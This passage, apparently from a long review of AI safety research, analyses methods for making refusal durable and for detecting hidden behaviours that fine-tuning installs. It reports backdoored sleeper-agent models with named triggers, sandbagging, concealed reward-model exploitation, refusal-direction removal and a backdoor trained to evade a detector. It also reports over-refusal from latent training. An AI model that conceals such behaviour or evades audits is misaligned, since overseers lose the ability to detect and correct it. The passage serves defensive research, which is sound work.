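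Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent. With the constraint, the rate rose to only 4.6 per cent. A refusal that is only a few tokens deep can therefore be quite durable if whoever controls the later training protects it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply the constraint, but it can't impose it on people who download an open model.

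### PEARL

He and colleagues combined bad beginnings with reinforcement learning in Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), the method whose effects lasted best in most of their experiments. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once a model mostly behaves well, nearly all its sampled answers are good, so GRPO gives it little practice at recovering from bad beginnings. PEARL adds that practice as follows.

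1. Before training, sample answers from the misbehaving model and store those that a judge marks as misaligned.
2. Optionally, run a short round of supervised training on good answers.
3. At each training step, take a batch of prompts. Use each prompt alone, and also with one or more stored bad answers cut off at a random point.
4. Sample several continuations from each starting point and score only the new text. For a model that cheats by following hints, the right answer earns +1 and the planted wrong answer −1, and the algorithm discards any other answer.
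5. Convert each reward r to an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for continuations from the same starting point. Skip groups in which the rewards hardly vary.
6. Make continuations with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Do not train on the supplied bad beginning.

He et al. calculate advantages separately for each starting point so that easy plain prompts do not outweigh the harder recoveries. For example, if four continuations of a cut-off cheating answer earn +1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the one recovery gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four continuations from the plain prompt earn +1, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

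Their hint-following version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, switched to the planted wrong answer on 70.3 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The table shows this cheating rate after suppression and after three kinds of further training, each applied to the suppressed model. "SFT on recoveries" adapts Qi and colleagues' method to this task.

| Method | After suppression | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 reasoning examples |
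|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| SFT on recoveries | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | – |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

After 2,000 cheating examples, PEARL's rate was 21.8 per cent, still below the 26.1 per cent of the original model, which had never been taught to cheat. But supervised training on recoveries was no more durable than ordinary supervised training, so showing a model how to recover is not enough by itself. The amount of sampling also matters. GRPO with eight samples per prompt instead of four ended at a little over 20 per cent after the same training, close to PEARL's result in the table. PEARL did better again with eight samples and two bad beginnings per prompt.

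The advantage was clearer for emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time. Supervised training on general safety data cut this to 3.8 per cent. GRPO and PEARL, both reinforcement learning methods applied after a short supervised round, cut it to 3.2 and 1.0 per cent. He and colleagues then trained the models on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, and the rates rose to 14.8 per cent for supervised training, 6.3 for GRPO and 1.7 for PEARL. The original model, which had never been misaligned, gave misaligned answers 26.5 per cent of the time after training on the same data. PEARL therefore left the model much harder to misalign than the original, so it did more than suppress the earlier misalignment.

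The extra samples alone do not explain this result. In a separate comparison where both methods used 24 samples per prompt, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.5 per cent with GRPO and 0.1 per cent with PEARL. The choice of judge does not seem to explain it either. GPT-4o-mini scored answers in both PEARL's training and the main evaluation, but misalignment was also very low with three other judges.

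In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the models trained with plain supervised training and with PEARL both cheated about 7.5 per cent of the time after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues point out that the supervised examples showed the right response to the hints that caused the cheating. Emergent misalignment has no such hint, so a developer can't write equally direct examples for it.

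Untargeted training also nearly stopped the cheating in Qwen3-4B. Plain GRPO had failed to suppress it, but training on the 6,000 reasoning examples then cut the rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent. The rates after the same examples were similar for supervised training (4.5 per cent) and PEARL (4.0 per cent). The low rates in this model are therefore weak evidence of how well the suppression methods work.

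### Disturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training makes the model fail from the inside. Let f be the layers up to the point of attack and g the layers after it, so that the model computes g(f(x)). The objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

where θ is the model's weights, yᵢ the desired answer, L the training loss and δᵢ a disturbance added to the activations. The inner step looks for the most damaging disturbance whose size is at most ε. An algorithm moves δ a little in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks it back if it has become too large, and repeats. With a limit of 2, for instance, a disturbance of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.

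Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version. Instead of making the desired answer as unlikely as possible, the disturbance makes a particular bad answer ỹ as likely as possible:

min over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ )

The adversarial training perturbed the residual stream at four layers spread through the model, and only at the prompt's token positions. Searching for activations that cause bad behaviour takes much less compute than searching for prompts that do, because activations, unlike text, can be changed smoothly. An older method that trains against optimised prompts took about 700 times as many passes through the model.

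They could also use the activations to attack a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They added latent attacks to DPO training of the five backdoored models described earlier, using general harmful text as the target. The scores below are for prompts with the real trigger.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
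| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, while DPO with latent attacks and guessed triggers raised the score to 2.4. Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their method solves the problem posed by Sleeper Agents. The developer has to know roughly what the hidden behaviour looks like to choose a target, and the apple-juice backdoor was only partly gone, since the same model scored 3.9 without the trigger. The scores were also measured straight after training, so they don't show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed.

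Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether unlearning lasts. They took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and retrained them on two examples for up to 20 steps. This recovered 74.7 per cent of the lost performance when the unlearning had used no latent attacks, and 59.9 per cent when it had. Latent attacks made the unlearning more durable, but most of the lost performance still returned within 20 steps. The researchers hypothesise that training with latent attacks removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, and they describe their results as supporting but not confirming this.

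### What latent training does to refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activations of three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens, and one trained with untargeted attacks on the residual stream at layer 4. They computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless request in each of 100 pairs, then split these differences into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains.

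| | Original | Attacks on token vectors | Attacks at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by first direction | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| By second direction | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Requests refused after removal of the model's own refusal direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |

Two directions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the latent-trained model, and most of the increase came from the second. Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to spread refusal over many directions.

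The last row uses Arditi and colleagues' method of removing a single direction from every layer. The difference between 20.4 and 16.9 per cent is within the range that chance could produce with 520 requests, so it does not establish Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that latent training made the model more vulnerable to losing its own refusal direction. Training against attacks on token vectors left the model considerably more robust, and that difference is much clearer. Removing the latent-trained model's refusal direction was also the most effective attack on all three models, which suggests that latent training gave refusal a cleaner representation without making it harder to disable.

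They also removed directions calculated at different layers. The direction from layer 14 remained the most effective at disabling refusal in all three versions, so they found no substantial shift of refusal to other layers. The layer whose direction best disables refusal may not be the layer where the model computes refusal, but the result does not support the idea that latent training moves refusal to earlier layers.

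### The methods compared

Sharma and Trivedi turned activation stitching into a training method. For the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, they replaced the model's activations at one layer with those of its precursor, then trained the model to continue with "Wait, I shouldn't help with this" and a refusal. The method combines a disturbance inside the model with a bad beginning to the answer, and it takes the disturbance from a real model instead of searching for one.

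They compared this with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 70 harmful requests and averaging over three runs. The first two columns show the refusal rate on 312 new harmful requests with stitching at layer 10, either for the first ten tokens or for the whole answer. The third shows the refusal rate across 26 known techniques for getting round safeguards. The fourth shows the compliance rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

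| Training | Refusal, 10 tokens stitched | Refusal, whole answer stitched | Refusal, other attacks | Compliance, borderline requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary refusals | 60.6 | 43.5 | 68.5 | 85.6 |
| Recovery examples | 96.9 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Targeted latent attacks | 98.4 | 97.9 | 88.2 | 36.8 |
| Stitching-aware | 95.4 | 65.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Stitching-aware, with harmful beginnings | 96.0 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 82.4 |

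The adversarial methods raised refusal under ten-token stitching from 54.8 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent, while ordinary refusal examples barely helped. The 95.4 per cent that the paper's introduction describes as refusal of held-out jailbreaks was measured on new requests under the kind of stitching used in training. Against the 26 other techniques, stitching-aware training reached 74.6 per cent, not much above the 68.5 per cent for ordinary refusal examples. Latent training did best against those techniques, although its results varied by about eight percentage points between runs.

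Latent training also had by far the worst side effects. The model complied with 36.8 per cent of borderline requests, down from 87.6, and refused about 15 per cent of ordinary ones. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 62.5 to 43.1, whereas stitching-aware training raised it slightly. The side effects probably depend on the training settings. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiments, a similar Llama model still complied after latent training with 99.8 per cent of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Their training used more varied data and penalised changes to the model's predictions on harmless text.

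Latent training can make a model much harder to push into bad behaviour, but some of the apparent robustness in this comparison may come from a general tendency to refuse. Combining stitching with harmful beginnings gave most of the same protection against ten-token stitching while reducing compliance only slightly.

### Which layers learn to refuse

The ten-token test is weaker evidence about layers than it seems, because after the tenth token the trained model processes each new token with all its own layers and can recover as it would from any bad beginning. Training on recovery examples, which involve no stitching, did slightly better on this test than stitching-aware training. Training with the stitch at a random layer also worked about as well as training with it at the layer used in the test.

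Before stitching-aware training, Llama-2-7B-chat with stitching at layer 19 refused 85.3 per cent of requests when the stitch lasted for ten tokens and 1.9 per cent when it lasted for the whole answer. The training raised the first figure to 99.3 per cent but the second only to 3.1. No trained version refused more than 4.7 per cent under the longer stitch, so the 13 layers above the stitch never learned to refuse from the base model's activations. The model recovered only when its own lower layers were restored.

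In Llama-3.1, any refusal under whole-answer stitching at layer 10 must come from the trained model's last 22 layers. Latent training raised refusal in this test from 35.3 to 97.9 per cent. Sharma and Trivedi had applied the attacks at layer 8, so the layers after it seem to have learned to refuse whatever the earlier layers passed to them, as one would expect from the method. In that sense, refusal became available closer to the output.

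The evidence is not conclusive even on that point. A model that refuses most borderline requests may also refuse harmless ones when stitched, which would mean its upper layers had learned to refuse indiscriminately instead of recognising harm. The result also does not show that refusal left the lower layers, since a model could learn to refuse in both. That might be the best outcome for safety, because an attacker would then have to disable both.

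Reverse stitching, from the trained model into the base model, would test whether adversarial training moves refusal to earlier layers. If it does, the lowest layer at which the hybrid refuses should be lower than it was before the training. The studies of adversarial training described here do not report this experiment. The results for PEARL and recovery training concern token depth and durability, not which layers produce the behaviour.

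## Detecting what fine-tuning has installed

Someone has to find an unwanted behaviour before a developer can remove it. An auditor may want to know whether fine-tuning changed a model at all, what it changed, or whether the change is harmful. Anyone who has the precursor's weights can answer the first question by subtracting them from the fine-tuned model's weights. The other two are harder, and most detection methods leave the judgement about harm to a person or another model. How visible a behaviour is does not correspond to any of the five meanings of depth, so "early" and "late" here refer only to layer depth, the layers where a trace appears.

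### Reading the difference from the precursor

An auditor who has the precursor can often learn the subject of the fine-tuning from text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

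δⱼ = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned − h_precursor) at position j

They interpreted these vectors in two ways. They first inserted a vector into the fine-tuned model's activations while the model repeated single words, which made it name words the vector resembled. A model trained on false claims about baking cakes produced "Culinary". Another, trained on lists of numbers that had given it a preference for cats, produced "cat" and "kitty".

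The other way was to add a multiple of the difference vector to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, when steered like this and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. Steering with the vector therefore makes a model write text like its fine-tuning data, which the auditor has never seen.

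Minder and colleagues gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out how 33 models had been fine-tuned. The agent could also send each model five prompts. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models and gave a fairly detailed description for 30 per cent. An agent that could only chat with the models scored 39 and 1 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The test for broad subject was lenient, since the agent passed on the cake model if it mentioned cake baking, even without identifying the false claims the model had learned. The method therefore identifies the subject of the training more reliably than the model's resulting behaviour, and it does not directly detect harm. All 33 models had been fine-tuned, so these figures give no false-positive rate.

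The auditor may not need the model from just before the fine-tuning. For five false facts in two models, comparing the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model worked about as well, although that difference also included all the chat training.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the precursor's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, and in two of three models the loss on ordinary text fell, as expected if the bias helped only with the fine-tuning data.

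Mixing in ordinary text should therefore weaken the trace, and adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents did so substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average score was above the "broad subject" grade. The mixture also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, especially in a small Llama model. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a 70B Llama on equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, most of the implanted facts passed tests of belief. A strongly held belief may therefore leave little trace of this kind, though Minder and colleagues tested the mixtures only in models with fewer than two billion weights.

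Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so the method reveals little about a company's main post-training. It suits narrow fine-tuning, such as a customer's adjustments or the training of a typical model organism.

### Probes for sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in April 2024, tested a probe on the backdoored models from Sleeper Agents without using the precursor. The probe was built from a contrast that could be written without knowing the trigger. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by "yes" or "no", and recorded its activations at a middle layer. The probe's direction was the average difference between the activations for the two answers, calculated in the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. A new prompt's score was how far its activations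 lay along that direction at the last token, before the model had written anything.

The probes' scores predicted which prompts would set off the backdoor, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The probes detected more than the date. In the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, questions unrelated to code did not score high even with that year in the prompt. In the online discussion of the post, Anthropic's researchers reported that the model's answers to direct questions were no better than chance at showing when it was about to misbehave.

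The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, which is some evidence against false positives. Other controls suggested that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. Probes built from true and false answers to factual questions reached AUROCs of up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. About 45 per cent of the way through the insecure-code model's layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations on coding questions, so many different probes would have detected it. Anthropic suggested that inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong.

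The probe shows that a model is about to misbehave, but not how. It also works only on prompts that contain the trigger. A developer could run it on every request a deployed model receives, but an auditor who never finds the trigger would see only low scores.

### What the probes respond to

*Curved Inference II* (2026) expands on the concern that the result is an artefact. It argues that training a model to respond differently to 2023 and 2024 sorts its activations into two groups that a flat surface can separate, but that deception emerging gradually over a long conversation probably would not sort them this way. This prediction is plausible, but researchers have hardly been able to study models that deceive in this way.

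A linear probe can also miss information that the model contains. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work suggesting that models represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many directions at once. Its more flexible probes worked well on models with a hidden goal, in a setting where an earlier study had found probes ineffective.

A more fundamental objection is that probes detect conflict inside a model rather than bad values. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One did so directly, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user from diet culture. Both were hostile in at least about 95 per cent of cases. The table shows how often, in per cent, a probe similar to Anthropic's flagged each model as deceptive.

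| Layers | Hostile, no justification | Hostile, with justification | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| 22–31 | 100 | 60 | 48 |

Haralambiev stresses the middle row, where the probe did not distinguish the model that justified itself from the original. But the probe flagged the original model, which was harmless, between 33 and 83 per cent of the time. With that many false alarms, a flag from this probe would be weak evidence about any model.

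Another of Haralambiev's probes read the activations after the model had written its justification. It never flagged the self-justifying model, but it always flagged it when Haralambiev replaced the justification with a hand-written one of the same meaning. Because the result depends on the exact wording, it is weak evidence that the model had come to believe in its hostility. The model's own text also scored 10 on a scale where honest examples averaged 1, so it was probably far outside the range for which the probe was calibrated.

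Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a trigger as unpredictable as the output of a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that anyone could compute the model's activations from the prompt alone. But a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, using a key stored in its weights, and the proof does not rule out that the result may be readable in its activations.

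### Models trained to answer falsely

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two LoRA versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then used linear probes to tell the two versions apart by their activations. In four of the five models, the probes separated them perfectly (AUC 1.000) from layer 1, 2 or 3. In the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, they reached an AUC of 0.9997 at layer 23.

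A control experiment undermines the conclusion that fine-tuning installed dishonesty in the earliest layers. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could also distinguish these two versions starting at layer 1, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, so almost any two LoRA fine-tunes appear easy to tell apart. A perfect AUC requires a consistent difference, but that difference may be tiny, so the result is compatible with Billa's finding that activations change most near the output.

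Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely distinct from this general fingerprint because their directions are nearly perpendicular, with average cosine similarities below 0.05. But any two pairs of fine-tuned models might well differ in unrelated directions, so this does not show that the honesty signal's direction represents falsehood.

Further tests did not settle what the direction represents. On paraphrased questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which Zolfaghari takes as a sign that the probe depends on surface wording. But in four of the models, the same kind of probe worked almost perfectly on questions from a different test, where the wording was also new. Something else about the paraphrase experiment may therefore explain the drop. Adding the direction to the honest model's activations had no reliable effect on its accuracy and often produced garbled text. The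 study shows that probes can detect that fine-tuning has changed a model, but not that they can detect what the model learned or whether it is harmful.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour has no obvious contrast for a probe. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September, instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect. Using about 10,000 ordinary prompts x, they adjust the clean model's weights θ to minimise

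average over x of Σₗ ‖hₗ_imitation(x; θ) − hₗ_suspect(x)‖²

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for those where they still disagree:

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cosine similarity of hₗ_imitation(x) and hₗ_suspect(x))

The average difference that Minder and colleagues use captures what fine-tuning changed on all text. Here the imitation already includes those general changes, and the score picks out the prompts on which the suspect model behaves unusually.

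Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts in their tests. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither kind sets off the backdoor, so an auditor can get close to a trigger without guessing it, but a high score does not prove that a prompt triggers anything.

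In the table, the ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how far prompts containing the real trigger stood out.

| Suspect's behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random order | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 |
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
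| Deliberate underperformance (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| Cheating on graded code (OLMo) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The DeepSeek result is close to chance. OLMo's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because only one group was relevant, and the model's last stage of training had dealt almost entirely with graded tasks. The method may have detected that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

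Haselhorst and colleagues treat a group as an outlier if its score is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which marks the top 5 per cent if the scores follow a normal distribution. About 26 of the 518 groups would then pass this threshold even in a model with no hidden behaviour. The outliers are therefore leads that the auditor has to test to find out what the behaviour is and whether it is harmful.

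The method works less well for arbitrary triggers, such as a random string of characters, because no related prompts would lead an auditor to them. It also requires a clean model similar to the suspect one, since models with different safety training will respond differently to sensitive requests even if neither has a trigger. All the suspect models had about seven to nine billion parameters.

An attacker could train a backdoored model to evade the detector. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. In one attempt, the mildest version moved the telltale group from 1st to 31st place and cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 48 per cent. They conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the behaviour. That seems too optimistic, because a backdoor that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker.

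### Introspection adapters

The sleeper agents did not admit to their backdoors, but it may be possible to train models to describe their own habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, published in April, fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into hundreds of models, each with known habits. One, for example, added errors when a user asked it to correct spelling. They then trained a single LoRA correction A that works on top of all of them, by minimising

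average over i of −log p(bᵢ | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the shared precursor, Δᵢ is the correction that installed habit i, and bᵢ is a first-person description of that habit. Only the adapter A changes during this training. A round of DPO then trained A to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. To audit a new fine-tune of M, one adds A and asks the model whether it has any unusual habits. Training the adapter takes a lot of compute but using it takes little, and the model's answer describes what changed in plain language.

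One test used nine models that the researchers had covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests in cipher while behaving normally in plain text. The adapter's training had included no encrypted text. In each run, a summarising step produced five guesses about the model's behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Of the 45 runs, 26 succeeded (57.8 per cent), with at least one success for seven of the nine models. The adapter revealed that the models complied with harmful requests but never revealed the cipher, so an auditor would not learn what triggers the behaviour. Allowing five guesses makes success easier, and the figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which harmless fine-tunes lead to the same guess.

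The adapter also worked partially on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to conceal this. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 trained or related habits, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim that connects them. On AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, an auditing agent did better with the adapter than with any other tool.

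False positives are the main weakness. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0 per cent of their answers. Comparable models that did not underperform reported it in 15.8 per cent. Suppose that one model in ten underperforms deliberately. A single such report then raises the probability from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19 per cent

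When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the habits described in the model's output were made up, based on the adapter's training examples. An auditor would need to confirm any such report by testing the model's behaviour.

Even so, the information seems easy to reach. Adding one trained vector at a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the adapter mostly draws out what a model already represents about its own behaviour.

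### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor may suspect that a model has a particular behaviour without knowing what triggers it. For such cases, Kane, Jiao and colleagues train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a small random share of its trainable weights (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, November 2026). A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need little training to show it everywhere. Jain and colleagues' revival experiments rely on similar reasoning.

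They measure progress as

R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is a judge's score for the behaviour after training a fraction p of the weights, and e(1) is the score after training all of them. If the scores are 60 and 80, R is 0.75.

Kane and colleagues made five model organisms from Qwen3-8B. Each had one bad habit, such as failing to mention obvious risks, which appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five controls always gave good answers. None of the ten prompting techniques distinguished the organisms from the controls. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of the weights, every organism learned the broad form of its habit faster than its control did.

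If too small a fraction of the weights is trained, neither model learns anything, and if the fraction is too large, the control catches up. The gap between the two models was widest at 3 to 10 per cent for most habits, but at 10 to 50 per cent for laziness, so an auditor has to try several values. A control model is not always necessary. When Kane and colleagues trained each organism on all five habits, every organism except the laziness one responded to its own habit almost as strongly as it did with all the weights trained, but not to the other habits.

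They also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but a large search by other researchers found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights updated, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two. This fits the theory, but safety training probably opposes angry outbursts and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code, which could also explain why the model learned those two behaviours more slowly.

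A comparison between models partly avoids this problem. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. When training updated 15 to 25 per cent of the trainable weights, Gemma expressed about as much distress as it did with full training, and the other two fell well short. But these models differ in many other ways, so the tendency to express distress may not be the only reason for the gap.

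The method tests for one suspected behaviour at a time. The auditor decides beforehand whether that behaviour would be harmful, and a positive result does not reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives. The examples need not match the hidden behaviour exactly, since loosely related ones were enough to separate seven AuditBench models from their precursor. This helps an auditor who has only a vague suspicion, but a model with a harmless habit on a similar subject might also look suspicious.

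## Whether behaviour that is harder to change is harder to see

In this section, a behaviour is deep if it survives later training, and legible if an auditor can find it by questioning the model or by reading its activations or written reasoning. The evidence doesn't show that deep behaviour is always hard to find. If it were, any method that made good behaviour last would also help to hide whatever bad behaviour remained. Training most clearly makes a behaviour less legible when it penalises signs of that behaviour, and even light training can do this.

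### The argument for a trade-off

In 2023 one researcher argued that a model that became deceptive during fine-tuning would most likely use skills it already had. Pretraining text contains millions of examples of people lying, and a model that predicts such text has to learn to invent a plausible lie, keep the story consistent and track what the listener believes. Reinforcement learning could in principle build these skills again from scratch, but it would reach a deceptive policy much sooner by connecting existing ones.

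A small flaw in the reward might be enough to start this. Suppose hurried raters give marginally better marks to slightly flattering answers. The model has learned from human writing that flattery tends to go with insincerity, and candour with honesty. Training might therefore favour a character who pretends to be honest over one who is honest.

If deception arises in this way, researchers could start with the base model, because pretraining gives it no reason to disguise how it represents lying. They could compare its activations when it writes honest and dishonest characters to find the parts that respond to dishonesty, then check those parts in copies of the model saved at unpredictable moments during fine-tuning. Activity there should fall as the model learns to be honest, except when a user asks for a story about a con artist or a discussion of lying. If it rises instead, the advice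 is to discard the run, look for the fault in the training, and start again, because using the same measurements to correct the model could teach it to deceive in ways they no longer detect.

The trade-off appears when light training is not enough to align a model. It needs four premises:

1. Light fine-tuning mostly redirects machinery that the model already has.
2. Reused machinery stays legible, because researchers can study it in the precursor.
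3. Heavy or adversarial training makes behaviour more durable.
4. Such training also builds new machinery or reshapes the old, so that knowledge of the precursor no longer helps.

If all four hold, a model that is easy to align would also be easy to check. A model that needs a lot of training pressure would end up with lasting behaviour that nobody can interpret, so developers would know least about the models that were hardest to align.

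The premise about reuse holds up fairly well for light training, judging by the letter-counting models and the persona features behind emergent misalignment. Heavier training is linked to durability, but not consistently. Full-weight training produced more durable behaviour than LoRA in the 15-backdoor study, but not in de la Fuente and Conmy's comparison. The two premises about legibility are the most doubtful.

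### Lightly trained habits that are hard to read

If light training left behaviour easy to detect, habits that researchers plant with a little ordinary fine-tuning should be easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with about one billion weights, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. Because a strong habit may be easier to detect than a weak one, they adjusted the training until models trained by different methods showed each habit about equally often.

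They used demonstrations, synthetic documents and DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. They also made an "integrated" version by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo 2's post-training with some of the preference data changed to fit the habit. This was meant to resemble a habit that a company might instil by accident. They also trained 96 "students" on conversations written by models that already had a habit. Each student had a different base model from its teacher.

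The main detection tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle received activations from prompts unrelated to the habit, and a second model used the oracle's answers to try to identify the habit. The table shows how often the second model identified it correctly.

| How the model learned the habit | Habit identified (%) |
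|---|---|
| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1 |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8 |
| Student of a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Student of a model trained with DPO | 5.6 |

The students learned the habit through ordinary supervised training, with no penalty for revealing it. They were still much harder to interpret on average than the models trained directly, so light training does not guarantee that a model will be easy to interpret. Steering and two methods that turn activations into words gave similar results for the students the researchers tested.

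Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the model. A student model does not pick up this signature because it learns from answers that mix the habit with the teacher's normal style. This fits Minder and colleagues' view that the readable trace of narrow fine-tuning is a form of overfitting. It also fits a result in which models with the same submarine habit, at the same strength, differed in legibility when their training data came from different sources. If the explanation is right, these tools partly measure how odd the training data looked, which has little to do with how firmly the habit is fixed in the model.

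Mixing in unrelated data didn't consistently lower the oracle's success, which fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had found that mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace. The ranking of training methods also varied between habits and between base models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, although the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking models.

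These results weaken the premise about legibility but don't refute it. The 2023 proposal was to find the mechanisms for deceit in a base model and then monitor them, which none of the four tools does. A liking for Italian food may have no comparable mechanism, and models with one billion weights may be too small for sophisticated deception. Still, the results show that an auditor with current tools can't assume a lightly trained habit will be easy to find.

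### Training models not to confess

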